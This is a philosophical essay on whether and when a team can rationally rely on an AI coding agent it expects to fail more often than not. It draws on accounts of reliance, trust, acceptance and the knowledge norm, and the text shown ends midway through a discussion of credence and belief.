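# Relying on an AI system without believing it will succeed

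## Belief, reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act or plan on the supposition that it will happen. People usually also believe that it will happen. For example, a commuter leaves the house at ten past eight because she believes that a train will leave at half past. But a person can rely on something without believing it will happen, and philosophers of trust and action have argued for decades about how far reliance can depart from belief. They mainly considered people who depend on other people. The question now also matters in practice to organisations that hand work to AI systems, because an organisation may know that a system often fails at a kind of task and still give it the task.

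Suppose a software team has an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The team needs code that would take a skilled programmer four hours to write. The team estimates a 40% chance that the agent will produce a correct result, based on its record on similar tasks. The team could have one of its engineers write the code, but it gives the task to the agent.

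### Belief and credence

To believe a claim is to take it to be true, in a way that depends on evidence. People normally cannot do this at will. If team members were each offered a thousand pounds to start the agent before lunch, they could decide to do it, but they could not simply decide to believe that the agent will succeed, even for the same sum. Disbelief is belief that the claim is false. Someone who has considered the claim and believes neither that it is true nor that it is false suspends judgment.

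Credence is a finer measure than belief. It is a degree of confidence in a claim, on the probability scale from 0 to 1. The team's credence that the agent will return a correct result is 0.4. If the team's credences obey the rules of probability, its credence that the agent will not return a correct result is 0.6.

The team does not believe that the agent will succeed. Whether it believes that the agent will fail is less clear, and depends on how belief relates to credence. On one common proposal, the Lockean thesis, a person believes a claim when her credence in it passes some threshold. If the threshold is just above one half, the team believes that the agent will fail, because its credence in failure is 0.6, but if the threshold is 0.9, the team suspends judgment. The higher threshold fits ordinary speech better, since someone who thinks rain is 60% likely would not say flatly that it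 is going to rain. On that reading, the team suspends judgment about whether the agent will fail but fully believes that it has about a 40% chance of success.

Doubt here means not believing that the system will succeed. It includes both a team that is sure the system will fail and a team that gives it a 0.4 probability of success.

### Reliance

It is tempting to think that nobody relies on a thing without believing that it will happen. Many philosophers reject this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, and follow Richard Holton's 1994 article *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe*. Holton held that a person who relies on something need not believe that it will happen. She has to "work around the supposition that it will", in the words that Ferrario quotes in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A supposition is a claim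 that one takes as given for some purpose, and one can suppose what one does not believe, as a chess player does in working out a reply to a move that may never come. (Philosophers use the word acceptance for adopting a claim as a premise in this way.)

Sanford Goldberg's 2020 definition, which Ferrario adopts, has the same central idea. Someone relies on X to φ when she acts "on the supposition that X will φ", where X may be a person, an artefact or a natural process and φ is whatever X is to do. Ferrario's examples include a ticket seller, a microwave door and the tide. The definition readily covers relying on the agent (X) to return correct code (φ).

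Ferrario adds, citing Goldberg, that someone can rely on X to φ without any belief about whether X will φ, and even without noticing that they are relying on it. This covers both a person who sits down on a chair without thinking about whether it will hold and one who sees a crack in a leg, forms no view either way, and sits down. Nearly everyone would grant that the first person relies on the chair. But her case doesn't help the team, which has put a number on the agent's chances and so needs a kind of reliance that is still possible after thinking about whether the agent will succeed.

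Holton's own example, a drama class exercise, comes closer. A student stands with her eyes shut in the middle of a circle of classmates, who spin her round until she loses her bearings. She then lets herself fall, and they catch her. Just before she lets go, she may well wonder whether they will, and she can fall without settling the question. Her decision in that moment is about what to do, and she may already believe that the others will catch her, come to believe it later, or never believe it.

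The student, however, may well have a credence over 0.9 that her classmates will catch her, even if she is too nervous to call it belief. Classmates rarely drop anyone, a teacher is watching, and being dropped would probably mean only a bruise. Her fall therefore supports reliance by someone who is uncertain, but it does not by itself support reliance by someone who, like the team, thinks failure is more likely than success.

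The team can rely on the agent without believing it will succeed, even if belief is defined by behaviour. *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* (1998) sets out an account on which believing a claim is being disposed to behave as if it were true, that is, in ways that would, other things being equal, best satisfy one's desires in a world where the claim holds. Giving the agent the job resembles behaving as if it will succeed. But in a world where the agent was going to succeed, it would also serve the team's ends to take an even-money bet on the result and to send all its engineers off to other work. The team refuses the bet and keeps an engineer free for the afternoon, so it supposes success for one plan but lacks the general disposition that the account requires.

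A team that keeps a spare engineer ready in case the agent fails hardly seems to be supposing that the agent will succeed, so on a strict reading of Goldberg's definition it may not be relying on the agent at all. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) quotes a looser formula from Freiman, on which relying is acting "in light of the probability that technology will perform successfully". A team that gives success a weight of 0.4 in its plans and failure a weight of 0.6 fits this formula. Both uses are worth keeping, as full reliance and partial reliance. A team relies fully on the agent when it reasons as if success were a fact and ignores the possibility of failure, for example by promising a client the code by evening and making no other arrangement. It relies partially when it gives success a weight in its reasoning but still allows for failure, for example by making the same promise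 with an engineer standing by.

Holton also distinguished relying on an event from relying on someone to act. In a passage that Ferrario quotes, he described planning on another person staying put because that person is motivated to stay, "and not just because you have no choice". A jailer who has locked the cell relies on the prisoner being there in the morning but does not rely on the prisoner to stay. Motives may not apply to software, but a similar distinction does. The team can rely on correct code being ready by Friday, or it can rely on the agent to produce it. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of success, and an engineer notices every failure in time, takes over, and gets the code right in 95% of those cases. The chance of correct code by Friday is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95, or 97%. The team may reasonably believe that the code will be ready while doubting that the agent will have written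 it.

Goldberg treats reliance as a way of acting, whereas Alonso (2014), in *What is reliance?*, treats it as a cognitive attitude with its own aim, which is to guide thought and action sensibly, given one's practical or theoretical ends. By Goldberg's definition, the team relies on the agent once the team does something, such as starting the run. By Alonso's, it may rely on the agent earlier, while someone is still thinking about the week's plans. Alonso's account also makes sense of the manager's thousand pounds, because people typically form and revise their reliance in response to practical considerations, and they do not form beliefs that way.

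### Trust

People rely on chairs and on the weather, but most philosophers think that trust requires more than reliance, and much of the literature concerns what else it requires. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argues that to trust a person is to rely on her goodwill towards oneself, as distinct from her habits, her fear, or motives that have nothing to do with oneself. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, repeats Baier's list of people who rely on others without trusting them, which includes the comedian, the advertiser and the blackmailer. A blackmailer, for example, relies heavily on his victim's fear of exposure but need not trust the victim. Baier thought that when things go wrong, a person who trusted can be betrayed, while one who merely relied can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock that breaks, which may disappoint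 its owner but cannot betray her.

Holton's counterexample to the view that trust is reliance on goodwill is the confidence trickster, who relies on a kind stranger's goodwill to get her money but does not trust her. Relying on goodwill is therefore not enough for trust. It may not be necessary either, since people seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill in them. In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Cogley tries to repair the account by tying trust to relationships with their own norms, such as friendship and parenting. On Cogley's version, the truster believes that the other person owes her goodwill, while the trickster does not believe this about his victim.

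Holton gave up on goodwill as what distinguishes trust from reliance. He proposed instead that trusting someone to do something means relying on her to do it and being ready to feel betrayed if she does not and grateful if she does. He called this taking a participant stance, which people take towards one another in relationships but seldom towards objects. A trickster whose victim keeps her purse shut may feel annoyed, or worried about the police, but he is unlikely to feel betrayed. The student in the drama class could let herself fall as she would onto a mattress, or she could trust her classmates to catch her, and Holton thought that she could decide to trust them.

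Holton's proposal leaves somewhat open when betrayal is a fitting response. Katherine Hawley tied it to commitment. For her, to trust someone is to believe that she has a commitment and to rely on her to meet it. In Hawley's example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, one colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and another eats the leftovers. If one day there are none, he goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint, because she never committed to feeding him. If they had talked about the next day's lunch and he had said how much he looked forward to it, he might fairly expect an apology.

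No account of trust is generally accepted, and some philosophers reject the view that trust is reliance plus something else. Kelsall denies that trust requires reliance. It is enough to believe that a person would keep a commitment if one relied on her to keep it. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) treats trust as a primitive stance that does not include goodwill, commitment or readiness to feel betrayed. Simpson thinks it is a mistake to look for a single attitude, because people use the word "trust" for several.

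The most important question in this literature for anyone in the team's position is whether trust requires belief. On the simplest doxastic accounts, A trusts B to do something only if A believes that B will do it. Non-doxastic accounts allow optimism or some other attitude in place of the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that favours the doxastic side, in which someone lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts and hopes for the best. The lender is optimistic, but she seems to have stopped trusting years ago. Doxastic accounts explain this easily, because she does not believe she will be repaid. By the same standard, the team at 0.4 does not trust the agent, and it would not trust a human contractor with the same record. This conclusion does not depend on the separate question of whether anyone can trust an AI system. *Limits of trust in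 medical AI* (2025) argues that no one can, because such systems have no goodwill towards us.

Reliance can continue under conditions that undermine trust. It does not require a free choice, and *The Practical Rationality of Trust* counts someone who depends on another only because she has to as merely relying. Reliance is also compatible with checking. A person who asks a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows in another car seems no longer to trust him. But a team that reads every line an AI agent writes still relies on the agent, though perhaps for less.

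### Possibility, rationality and permissibility

People who argue about using a doubtful system tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether someone can rely on a system without believing it will succeed, whether doing so is rational for that person, and whether it is permissible when it may harm others.

Holton's definition and the example of the student in the circle show at most that a person can rely on something while uncertain, not that doing so is sensible. A gambler can foolishly plan to pay the rent with his winnings from a horse that he gives one chance in ten.

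Whether the reliance is rational depends on what the team stands to gain and lose, so the answer can change while the team's state of mind stays the same. If a run costs five pounds and the team's tests would expose any faulty result within minutes, trying the agent first looks sensible at a 40% chance of success and might well look sensible at 20%. If the agent instead works directly on the company's only copy of its customer records, where a wrong step would destroy them, relying on it is reckless even though the team's credence is still 40%.

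Whether reliance is permissible also depends on how it affects people outside the team. Suppose the code calculates doses for a hospital's infusion pumps, the team collects its fee on delivery, and mistakes will come to light only long afterwards. The team might benefit, on average, from shipping whatever the agent returns, but the patients would bear the risk without having been asked. Reliance can therefore serve the team's ends and still be wrong. It can also be foolish without wronging anyone, as when a team spends its own time and money on a hopeless run.

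The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a partly similar distinction between trust that is plausible (the conditions for it exist), justified (it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence) and well-grounded (the other person is trustworthy). Plausibility corresponds roughly to possibility, and justification to rationality. The encyclopedia has no separate category for harm to third parties, perhaps because it mostly discusses the risk to the truster, who may lose what she has entrusted to someone else.

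Confusing these questions can mislead both a team's critics and its managers. The team could have been reckless with the customer records while keeping its 0.4 estimate in mind, but a critic may assume that nobody would have run the agent without believing in it, and so infer belief from the recklessness. A manager may take the fact that reliance is possible without belief as permission to ship the code for the pumps, even though that fact doesn't settle what the team owes the patients.

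## Planning on success without believing in it

A climber has to get down a cliff, and her only rope is an old one that she doubts will hold her. Holton used a similar example to answer the objection that relying on something is just believing that it will happen. According to the objector, nobody hangs her whole weight from a rope without believing in it, whatever she says about her doubts. Holton replies that the climber relies on the old rope only because she has no alternative, and would switch if someone offered her a better one. A climber who was confident in the old rope would see no need to switch. Both would make the same descent, so we can't tell from the descent which of them believes the rope will hold.

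Confidence comes in degrees, though, so the contrast is a little less sharp. A climber who is almost certain of the old rope might still swap it for a new one if that took no effort, but she wouldn't wait for hours on a cold ledge to get it, as a climber who doubted the rope would. The software team with the 40% agent resembles the doubter. It would pay twice as much per run for an agent that succeeded nine times in ten, which would be odd if it already believed that its present agent was going to succeed.

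The example shows that the climber lacks a belief, but not what guides her in its place. She takes for granted that the rope will hold when she chooses footholds, decides where to rest and shouts down to a friend to put the kettle on.

### Belief and acceptance

Most philosophers who have tried to describe this state call it acceptance. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argued that beliefs are not the only attitudes that guide practical reasoning, and that practical pressures can make it reasonable for a person to accept a claim in one context that they would not accept in another. *The cognitive attitude of rational trust* (Frost-Arnold, 2012) takes up an example in which three people are deciding whether to build a house together. Each subcontractor has given them a range of prices, and they agree to assume that every one will charge the top of the range.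 Suppose five subcontractors each quote between £40,000 and £50,000. The three then deliberate as if the house will cost £250,000, although each of them may privately expect it to cost about £225,000.

Bratman draws four contrasts between belief and acceptance, and the house illustrates all of them. A reasonable belief stays the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on the context. If the three were betting on the final bill, they would not use £250,000. Evidence shapes belief, because a believer is concerned with truth, whereas the three adopted the high figures to keep their discussion simple. They also chose to adopt those figures, whereas people cannot normally choose their beliefs. Finally, a person's beliefs should all be consistent with one another, but the three would not have contradicted themselves by using the bottom figures a week earlier to work out the least a house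 could cost. Frost-Arnold adds that consistency still matters within a context. The three can't use the top of the roofer's range to decide how much to borrow and the bottom of it to decide how much they will have left for furniture.

According to Bratman, people bring their beliefs to every decision as a default background, then adjust that background for the particular decision. They can add a claim they don't believe by accepting it. They can also set aside a claim they do believe, which Frost-Arnold calls bracketing the belief. For example, a walker who is fairly sure that a snake is harmless may still keep well away from it.

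L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction at about the same time, most fully in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, belief is a passive feeling that something is so, and accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. A barrister who feels sure that her client is guilty can accept in court that he is innocent. Cohen also asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors can't help believing or what they choose to accept. Frost-Arnold reads Cohen's acceptance as a mental act, whereas Bratman's is a state that someone can be in for weeks. Cohen also held that nobody can accept two different propositions at the same time. Frost-Arnold prefers Bratman's version because people plainly trust several others at once.

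Cohen also held that acceptance is all-or-nothing, whereas belief runs from an inkling to a feeling of certainty. In his view, a person who accepts some claims also accepts whatever she takes to follow from them, but she can believe the claims without believing what follows. This matters when one plan relies on several doubtful claims. Suppose the team schedules three separate jobs for the agent this week, each with an independent 40% chance of success. If the team accepts that each job will succeed, it also has to accept that all three will, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. A team that tracks its credences can notice the risk, because its credence that all the jobs will succeed falls as jobs are added. Acceptance has no degrees, so it doesn't reflect that fall. A team that works by acceptance should therefore keep its doubtful premises in separate plans where it can. Bratman's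 version allows this, since a premise accepted in one context need not be accepted in the next.

### What the team can schedule

Frost-Arnold builds an account of trust on Bratman's distinction. A trusts B to do something if and only if A's "adjusted cognitive background" includes the proposition that B will do it. This background contains everything A takes for granted in her practical reasoning in a particular context. A may take the proposition for granted because she believes it and has no reason to set it aside, or because she accepts it without believing it. Either way, she plans on B doing it, and her plans can go wrong if B doesn't. Frost-Arnold uses "trust" in its loose everyday sense and notes that the account applies equally to reliance, so it can cover the team and its agent whether or not software can betray a person.

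The account allows someone to rely in one context and not in another without changing her mind about anything. She may trust a friend with a secret when it would do her little harm if it got out, but not in company where it could ruin her reputation. Her opinion of the friend is the same in both cases, but she risks more harm in the second.

The team can treat its agent this way. On Monday morning, a manager planning the afternoon takes it as given that the agent will return correct code by two o'clock. She books the test server for two and asks a colleague to review the code at three. If the agent fails, an hour of server time is wasted and the colleague does something else. She should not assume success when she talks to the client, since a broken promise could lose the contract, or when she decides whether every engineer can go on holiday that week. For those decisions, and for forecasting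 how often the agent will succeed or betting on a run, the team should use its 0.4 estimate.

The manager accepts success when planning the afternoon because a wasted hour matters little beside the time she stands to save. In principle, she could weigh the odds and stakes of each booking without accepting anything, but she would then have to consider two versions of the afternoon in every later decision, and four once a second uncertain job came in. Acceptance lets her do the weighing once, when she decides what to take as given, and then plan as though the matter were settled. It also gives the manager, the tester and the reviewer one timetable to work from, much as the high figures gave the housebuilders one budget, and they can all use it without agreeing about the odds. The manager relies fully on the agent within one small plan, while the team relies on it only partially over the whole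 week.

Acceptance in this sense is stronger than supposition. Frost-Arnold describes a cat owner who sees a news story about severe allergies and wonders what she would do if she became allergic to her cat. She concludes that she might have to find it a new home, but she does not ring the animal shelter, because she is only supposing. If she had accepted the premise, she would have thought she had a reason to ring. Similarly, a team that daydreams about a free afternoon is only supposing that the agent will succeed, but it has accepted this if it books the server. (Holton and Goldberg both define reliance by "supposition", but they mean a supposition that people act on, which Frost-Arnold would rather call an assumption.) Because acceptance leads to action, it is not entirely independent of evidence, and Frost-Arnold thinks that overwhelming evidence against a claim makes it unreasonable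 to accept it in almost any context.

### Reliance as an attitude with its own aim

Alonso (2017) reaches a similar position from the theory of intention in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, which also uses the example of a climber's rope. Someone who relies on the rope's holding and someone who believes that it will hold are both disposed to intend to climb down, to work out a route and to make the moves, on the premise that the rope will hold. But a belief is correct if it is true, while reliance is correct if it guides a person's reasoning in a way that serves her ends and values, which Alonso calls "sensible guidance".

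The two standards nearly coincide for the climber, since relying on a rope that breaks serves none of her goals. They can differ, as when a mathematician assumes that a claim is true in order to derive a contradiction and refute it. Her assumption guides her well even though she thinks it is false. Alonso counts this as reliance, while Frost-Arnold would presumably call it supposition. The team's reliance on its agent resembles the climber's, because planning the afternoon around finished code helps the team only if the agent finishes it.

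Alonso's conditions for justified reliance are practical. The person must have a goal and good reason to believe that relying on the claim is a means to it. If her success depends on the claim being true, she must also lack sufficient evidence that it is false. She does not need sufficient evidence that it is true, which she would need to justify believing it.

Alonso wants this account partly to explain how people can intend to do things they are not sure they will manage. Some philosophers, among them Gilbert Harman and David Velleman, hold that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. By that standard, a smoker who has failed to quit several times and does not expect to succeed now cannot intend to quit. Alonso thinks he can, as long as he relies on the thought that if he forms the intention, he will carry it out. In another of Alonso's cases, someone wants to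 dance the tango on Saturday with Maria, who is indecisive and has promised only to let him know. He has no view about whether she will agree, but he can still intend that they dance, and plan for it, by relying on her agreement. If Alonso is right, the team can sincerely intend to have the agent write the code this week, and does not have to say that it is only giving the agent a try.

Alonso and Frost-Arnold differ about the confident climber. Frost-Arnold holds that her belief that the rope will hold can guide her by itself, and that acceptance is needed only where belief is missing. Alonso holds that once a belief starts to guide action, it gives rise to a further attitude of reliance, so the confident climber and the doubter share this attitude but differ in whether it comes from a belief. Alonso's view neatly explains why their descents look alike, while Frost-Arnold's requires fewer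 attitudes. The disagreement matters little for the team, which has no belief in success.

### Choosing to believe

In *The Will to Believe*, a lecture published in 1896, William James argued more boldly that people are sometimes entitled to adopt a belief without sufficient evidence. The choice between two hypotheses must be one that the evidence cannot settle. It must also be live (both strike the person as real possibilities), forced (she cannot avoid choosing) and momentous (for example, the opportunity is unique or the decision irreversible). James said that leaving the question open in such cases is itself a decision, and that it risks missing the truth.

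James's best examples are beliefs that help make themselves true. A man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him, and is friendly to her, often turns out to be right. If he stays aloof until he has proof, he will probably never get it. James also had scientific inquiry in mind, and said that a chemist who finds a hypothesis live enough to spend a year testing it believes in it "to that extent".

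James was measuring belief here largely by willingness to act, and acceptance can supply much of what he wanted. The chemist can plan a year's experiments on the premise that the hypothesis is true while giving it one chance in five. The climber seems to meet all of James's conditions, but she has to choose only between going down and staying put, and she can do that without settling whether the rope will hold. Her confidence doesn't affect the rope's strength. Acceptance may fall short where success depends on the feeling of confidence itself, as it perhaps does for a gymnast about to attempt a difficult vault, and James's argument still applies in such cases.

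There are other reasons to prefer acceptance. Most philosophers doubt that people can form beliefs at will, and James largely agreed about hypotheses that a person already disbelieves. Frost-Arnold therefore sets willed belief aside as a rather radical option. Someone who did manage it might not keep the belief for long. According to Keren's *Trust and Belief*, people arguably cannot keep a belief once they find that nothing connected with its truth supports it or caused them to hold it. If the belief did last, it would also affect decisions where it wasn't useful. If the team talked itself into believing that the agent will succeed, it would carry that belief into the client meeting and the staffing plan, and it would lose the estimate of 0.4 that it had used to decide where to be careful.

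Reliance without belief is not wishful thinking, because wishful thinking is belief produced by desire. Alonso points out that a person may rely on something because she badly wants it to happen and still not believe that it will.

### The charge of pretence

Judith Baker argued in 1987 that trust without belief would be something like pretence. Baker thought that someone accused of a crime who says she is innocent wants her friends to believe her, and that their acting as if she were innocent is a poor substitute.

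Frost-Arnold replies that this leaves out a possibility between believing and pretending. A loyal friend who is unsure whether the accused woman is innocent can still draw up the guest list for a dinner party on the premise that she is, and so invite her. Someone who was pretending to trust her would also have to plan how to make everything seem normal and hide any sign of doubt. A friend who accepts her innocence for the purposes of the guest list doesn't have to do this.

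Frost-Arnold uses the same distinction to criticise Holton, who described trust as a kind of acting-as-if. Holton compared the student in the circle to an unbeliever in a strict religious society who decides to act as a believer would. But the unbeliever may only want to stay on good terms with the neighbours, and may never use a religious doctrine as a premise for anything. Likewise, someone who tells a friend a secret to catch her spreading it appears to trust her, but is planning on the premise that she will talk. Unlike the manager who books the test server, a software company that ran an agent in front of investors while an engineer in the next room wrote the code they saw would only be pretending to rely on it.

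The reply works better for guest lists than for a friend's word. Keren objects that acceptance is tied to a context, so someone could accept a friend's story in one conversation and say in the next that he doesn't know whether it is true. Few friends would feel trusted by that. In a related case from Pamela Hieronymi, someone goes to a restaurant to keep an appointment while doubting that the other person will come. Hieronymi thinks the other person would feel a lack of trust on hearing of the doubt, and she reserves the name "full-fledged" trust for trust with belief. Frost-Arnold finds it just as natural for the other person to apologise for having given cause for doubt and to thank the doubter for the trust.

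Baker and Keren seem to be right about the accused friend, since she is asking to be believed. But their objection concerns trust between people, and nobody asks the climber to believe in her rope or the team to believe in its agent. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for views like Holton's that also suggests trust and reliance differ: people rely on things for practical reasons but do not seem to trust for such reasons, which makes it hard to see how trust could be a form of reliance. People also accept things for practical reasons, so acceptance fits reliance more naturally than it fits trust.

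### Back-up plans

People who rely on something doubtful usually prepare for its failure, and these preparations are a problem for any account based on acceptance. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, imagines a parent who lends a car to a teenager, hoping to build trust between them, and buys extra insurance. In buying the insurance, the parent acts on the thought that the car might well not come back safely, rather than taking its safe return for granted, so she seems not to trust the teenager by Frost-Arnold's definition. Carter thinks that she does, since the teenager can still betray her, and concludes that the definition is too narrow.

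Frost-Arnold had already distinguished merely hypothetical back-up planning from back-up planning that leads to action. A teacher who has invited a guest speaker can wonder what she would do if the speaker forgot to come, as the cat owner wondered about allergies, and trust the speaker no less. But if she looks for a film to show instead, writes questions about it and takes it to class, she is trying to make herself less vulnerable to the speaker. Frost-Arnold thinks that a teacher who does enough of this does not trust the speaker, and that one who does a little both trusts and does not trust her. The parent has paid for a policy, so Frost-Arnold's verdict on her would be mixed at best.

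Keren holds the stricter view that trust is incompatible with taking such precautions. He borrows Joseph Raz's idea that an authoritative command gives a person both a reason to obey and a reason not to act on certain other reasons of her own. Keren thinks that reasons for trust are likewise reasons not to act on the considerations that favour precautions. In his example, a shop owner leaves an employee alone with a lot of money in the till while she runs an errand, but switches on the security camera before she goes. Unlike the climber, who relies without belief, she may believe that the employee is trustworthy, but Keren says she does not trust him not to steal.

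Carter replies that Keren's point is most convincing about testimony. Someone who looks for further evidence before believing a speaker is no longer taking the speaker's word. Insurance is different because it limits the damage if the teenager crashes but doesn't make a crash less likely. Hiring people to ride along in the car would be a precaution meant to prevent a crash. Carter also notes that Keren, in a 2019 paper, denies trust only to someone who takes "every precaution", which is much easier to agree with.

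The dispute is about trust, and in the 2019 passage Keren allows that a person who takes every precaution may still be relying. Carter's argument still counts against the idea that the team *accepts* that the agent will succeed, because a team that pays an engineer to wait is not taking success for granted in that decision.

One possible answer is that these are different contexts. The team accepts success when it books the server but not when it decides on staffing. Frost-Arnold allows for something similar when describing people who bracket a weak belief in contexts where they are trying to reduce their vulnerability. The answer is reasonable as long as contexts are fairly large and stable. If every decision were its own context, saying that the manager accepted success when she booked the server would add nothing to saying that she booked it.

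When a plan includes both the agent and its back-up, it seems better to say that the plan rests on a different premise. With an engineer on standby, the team needs to accept only that the code will be ready by Friday, and it can also believe this, because the probability is 97%. Carter's parent may be doing something similar with her money. Once she has the insurance, she can plan next month's spending on the premise that she won't have to pay for a new car, whatever she thinks of the teenager's driving.

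## How much confidence reliance requires

When the manager books the test server for two o'clock, she accepts that the agent's code will be ready, although she puts the chance at 40%. Calling this acceptance doesn't settle whether 40% is high enough to justify the booking, or whether she should still book the server for an agent that succeeded one time in ten.

Philosophers disagree about how much confidence she needs. Timothy Williamson, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley hold that people should reason only from what they know, so she shouldn't plan on the code being ready unless she knows it will be. Holton thinks she can rely on the agent without believing it will succeed, as long as she doesn't believe it will fail. Decision theorists think she should rely on the agent whenever that has a better expected result than her other options, so 5% confidence may be enough for one decision and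 95% too little for another.

Two more cases help test these answers alongside the 40% agent. In the first, from Stephen Schiffer, Jane takes an umbrella on a walk although her credence that it will rain is only 0.4. In the second, a patient with a fatal disease accepts a last treatment that works for one person in ten. Jane, the patient and the team all seem to act sensibly, though Jane doesn't believe it will rain, the patient doesn't believe she will be cured, and the team doesn't believe its agent will succeed.

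### The knowledge norm

People often criticise an action by pointing out what the person did not know. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley give the example of a sous-chef who is told to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If he takes it out without knowing whether it is done, he has made a mistake, even if the cake turns out to be perfect. In another example, someone holds a one-dollar ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize, and a stranger offers her a cent for it. She reasons that she will lose, so the ticket will bring her nothing and she should take the cent. Her premise has a 99.99% chance of being true, but the reasoning is absurd, since the ticket is worth fifty cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley explain the mistake by saying that she doesn't know she will lose.

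Under the knowledge norm, a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Knowledge is also enough, provided that the best choice depends on whether the claim is true. Williamson made the similar point that someone who cannot truly say she knows her door is locked is not entitled to reason from the premise that it is. According to *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, the main source of controversy is the requirement of knowledge rather than something weaker.

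The norm applies to a person's reasons, and people can do the right thing for a bad reason. If the stranger offers five dollars for a ticket with an average return of two, the owner should sell, but not on the ground that she will lose. A doctor may be right to perform a dangerous operation but wrong to do so on the ground that the patient will survive. The norm therefore allows the dying patient to accept the treatment and the team to keep its agent running, but the patient shouldn't reason from the premise that the treatment will cure her, and the manager shouldn't reason from the premise that the code will be ready.

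Schiffer raised the umbrella case in 2007 as a counterexample. Jane doesn't know that it will rain, and her credence of 0.4 seems enough by itself to justify carrying an umbrella. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that her reason is something she does know, that rain is likely enough to make the umbrella worth carrying. They point out that if she had believed it would rain, she might have cancelled the walk. They mean epistemic chances, which depend on a person's total knowledge. For example, a driver who asks five people the way to a restaurant and is told by three of them to turn left can know that it is more likely to be on the left. Similarly, a team that has watched its agent complete 40 of its last 100 similar tasks can know that the next attempt has about a 40% chance of success, and can reason from that.

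This makes the norm much less demanding than it first sounded, since it now allows all three people to act as they do, as long as they know the odds. Schiffer objects that Jane might not know them, and might even lack the concept of probability. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that such a person can act on the facts that make rain likely, such as the dark clouds, without having any view about chances. If Jane rushes out with her umbrella before she has time to learn how likely rain is, they say that she breaks the norm but has a good excuse. They compare her to someone who can be excused for having inconsistent beliefs because he is too busy fighting off an axe murderer to sort them out. But if the sky made Jane 40% confident of rain, and a sky like that should, she doesn't seem to have done anything that needs an excuse.

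The norm also seems too strict about the manager's timetable. Engineers reasonably calculate with Newton's laws, which they know are only approximately true, because doing so makes the work easier and the error won't matter. The manager does something similar when she plans an afternoon on the premise that the code will be ready. Her premise is more likely to cause a problem than Newton's laws are, but if it does, she loses an hour of server time.

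### Holton's asymmetry

Holton's condition treats belief in success and belief in failure differently: reliance doesn't need the first, but the second makes it irrational. The argument depends on a requirement that plans be consistent with beliefs, and it has four steps:

1. To rely on something is to build one's plans on the supposition that it will happen.
2. Plans are for carrying out, so a rational person's plans must be able to succeed in the world as she believes it to be.
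3. If she believes that the thing will not happen, a plan that depends on its happening cannot succeed in that world.
4. Therefore she cannot rationally rely on something that she believes will not happen.

If she has no belief either way, the third step doesn't apply. Her beliefs don't rule out the plan working, so she can adopt it without inconsistency.

Bratman had found the same asymmetry in intention. In *Planning on a Prior Intention*, Alonso (2020) borrows Bratman's example of someone who sets out on a difficult rescue. The rescuer is determined to succeed but, on reflection, believes neither that he will succeed nor that he will fail. Bratman thinks he can still intend to carry out the rescue. If he believed he would fail, his intention would conflict with that belief.

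Velleman, who ties intention to belief, asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Saturday if he himself is agnostic about it. Bratman answers that an agnostic can make conditional plans, such as going to a basketball game if he gets to Chicago and cooking at home if he doesn't. Alonso would also allow the agnostic to buy a ticket for the game in reliance on getting there, just as the would-be tango dancer could plan on Maria's agreement.

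The second step of Holton's argument is about what a rational planner's plans must be like, so the argument doesn't show that relying on something one disbelieves is impossible. A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes seem to do it sensibly. Alonso discusses a case from Alfred Mele in which a basketball team is four points behind with three seconds left, and its player Dumars is about to take a foul shot. The team has a standing plan for this situation, and the players think it will probably break down after the first shot, but they still have to carry it out together. Alonso points out that Dumars can prepare for a later shot only on the assumption that a teammate will get the ball to him. At each step, the players take for granted the success of other steps that they think will probably fail.

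This is reasonable because if an earlier step fails, they lose the game whatever they have planned, so they may as well prepare only for success. Holton could reply that their plans are conditional, so that Dumars intends only to shoot *if* the ball reaches him. But he has to start moving before he knows whether it will, and he then acts on the supposition that it will.

In a footnote to the 2020 article, Alonso relaxes the requirement that one lack sufficient evidence of failure, and suggests that any credence in success above zero might be enough. Donald Davidson had proposed the same minimum for intention. On that view, the players can rely on each other, and the team can rely on its agent, even when success is very unlikely.

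### Does a 60% chance of failure amount to disbelief?

On the Lockean thesis with a threshold just above one half, the team believes that the agent will fail, so by Holton's condition it should not rely on the agent. By the same reasoning, Jane believes that it will stay dry, so she should not rely on rain. But it is not irrational for her to take an umbrella, so some part of this reasoning must be wrong.

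The best candidate is the idea that a credence of 0.6 is a belief. Weatherson's *Knowledge* (2024) quotes a passage in which Julia Staffel writes that reasoning from an outright belief, unlike reasoning with a high credence, involves taking the belief for granted and ruling out the possibility that it is false. The team hasn't ruled out success, because it paid for the run and the manager asked a colleague to review the result.

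Even very high credence may not be enough for belief. Lara Buchak describes a conference where someone's phone disappears while one man and two women are in the room, and men commit 98% of phone thefts. The owner can be highly confident that the man took it. But in *Belief*, MacFarlane (2023) agrees with Buchak that it would be wrong to resent him because of the statistics, since resentment requires belief and they don't supply it. If the owner had noticed a suspicious bulge in his jacket, she might have believed he took the phone while being less than 98% confident.

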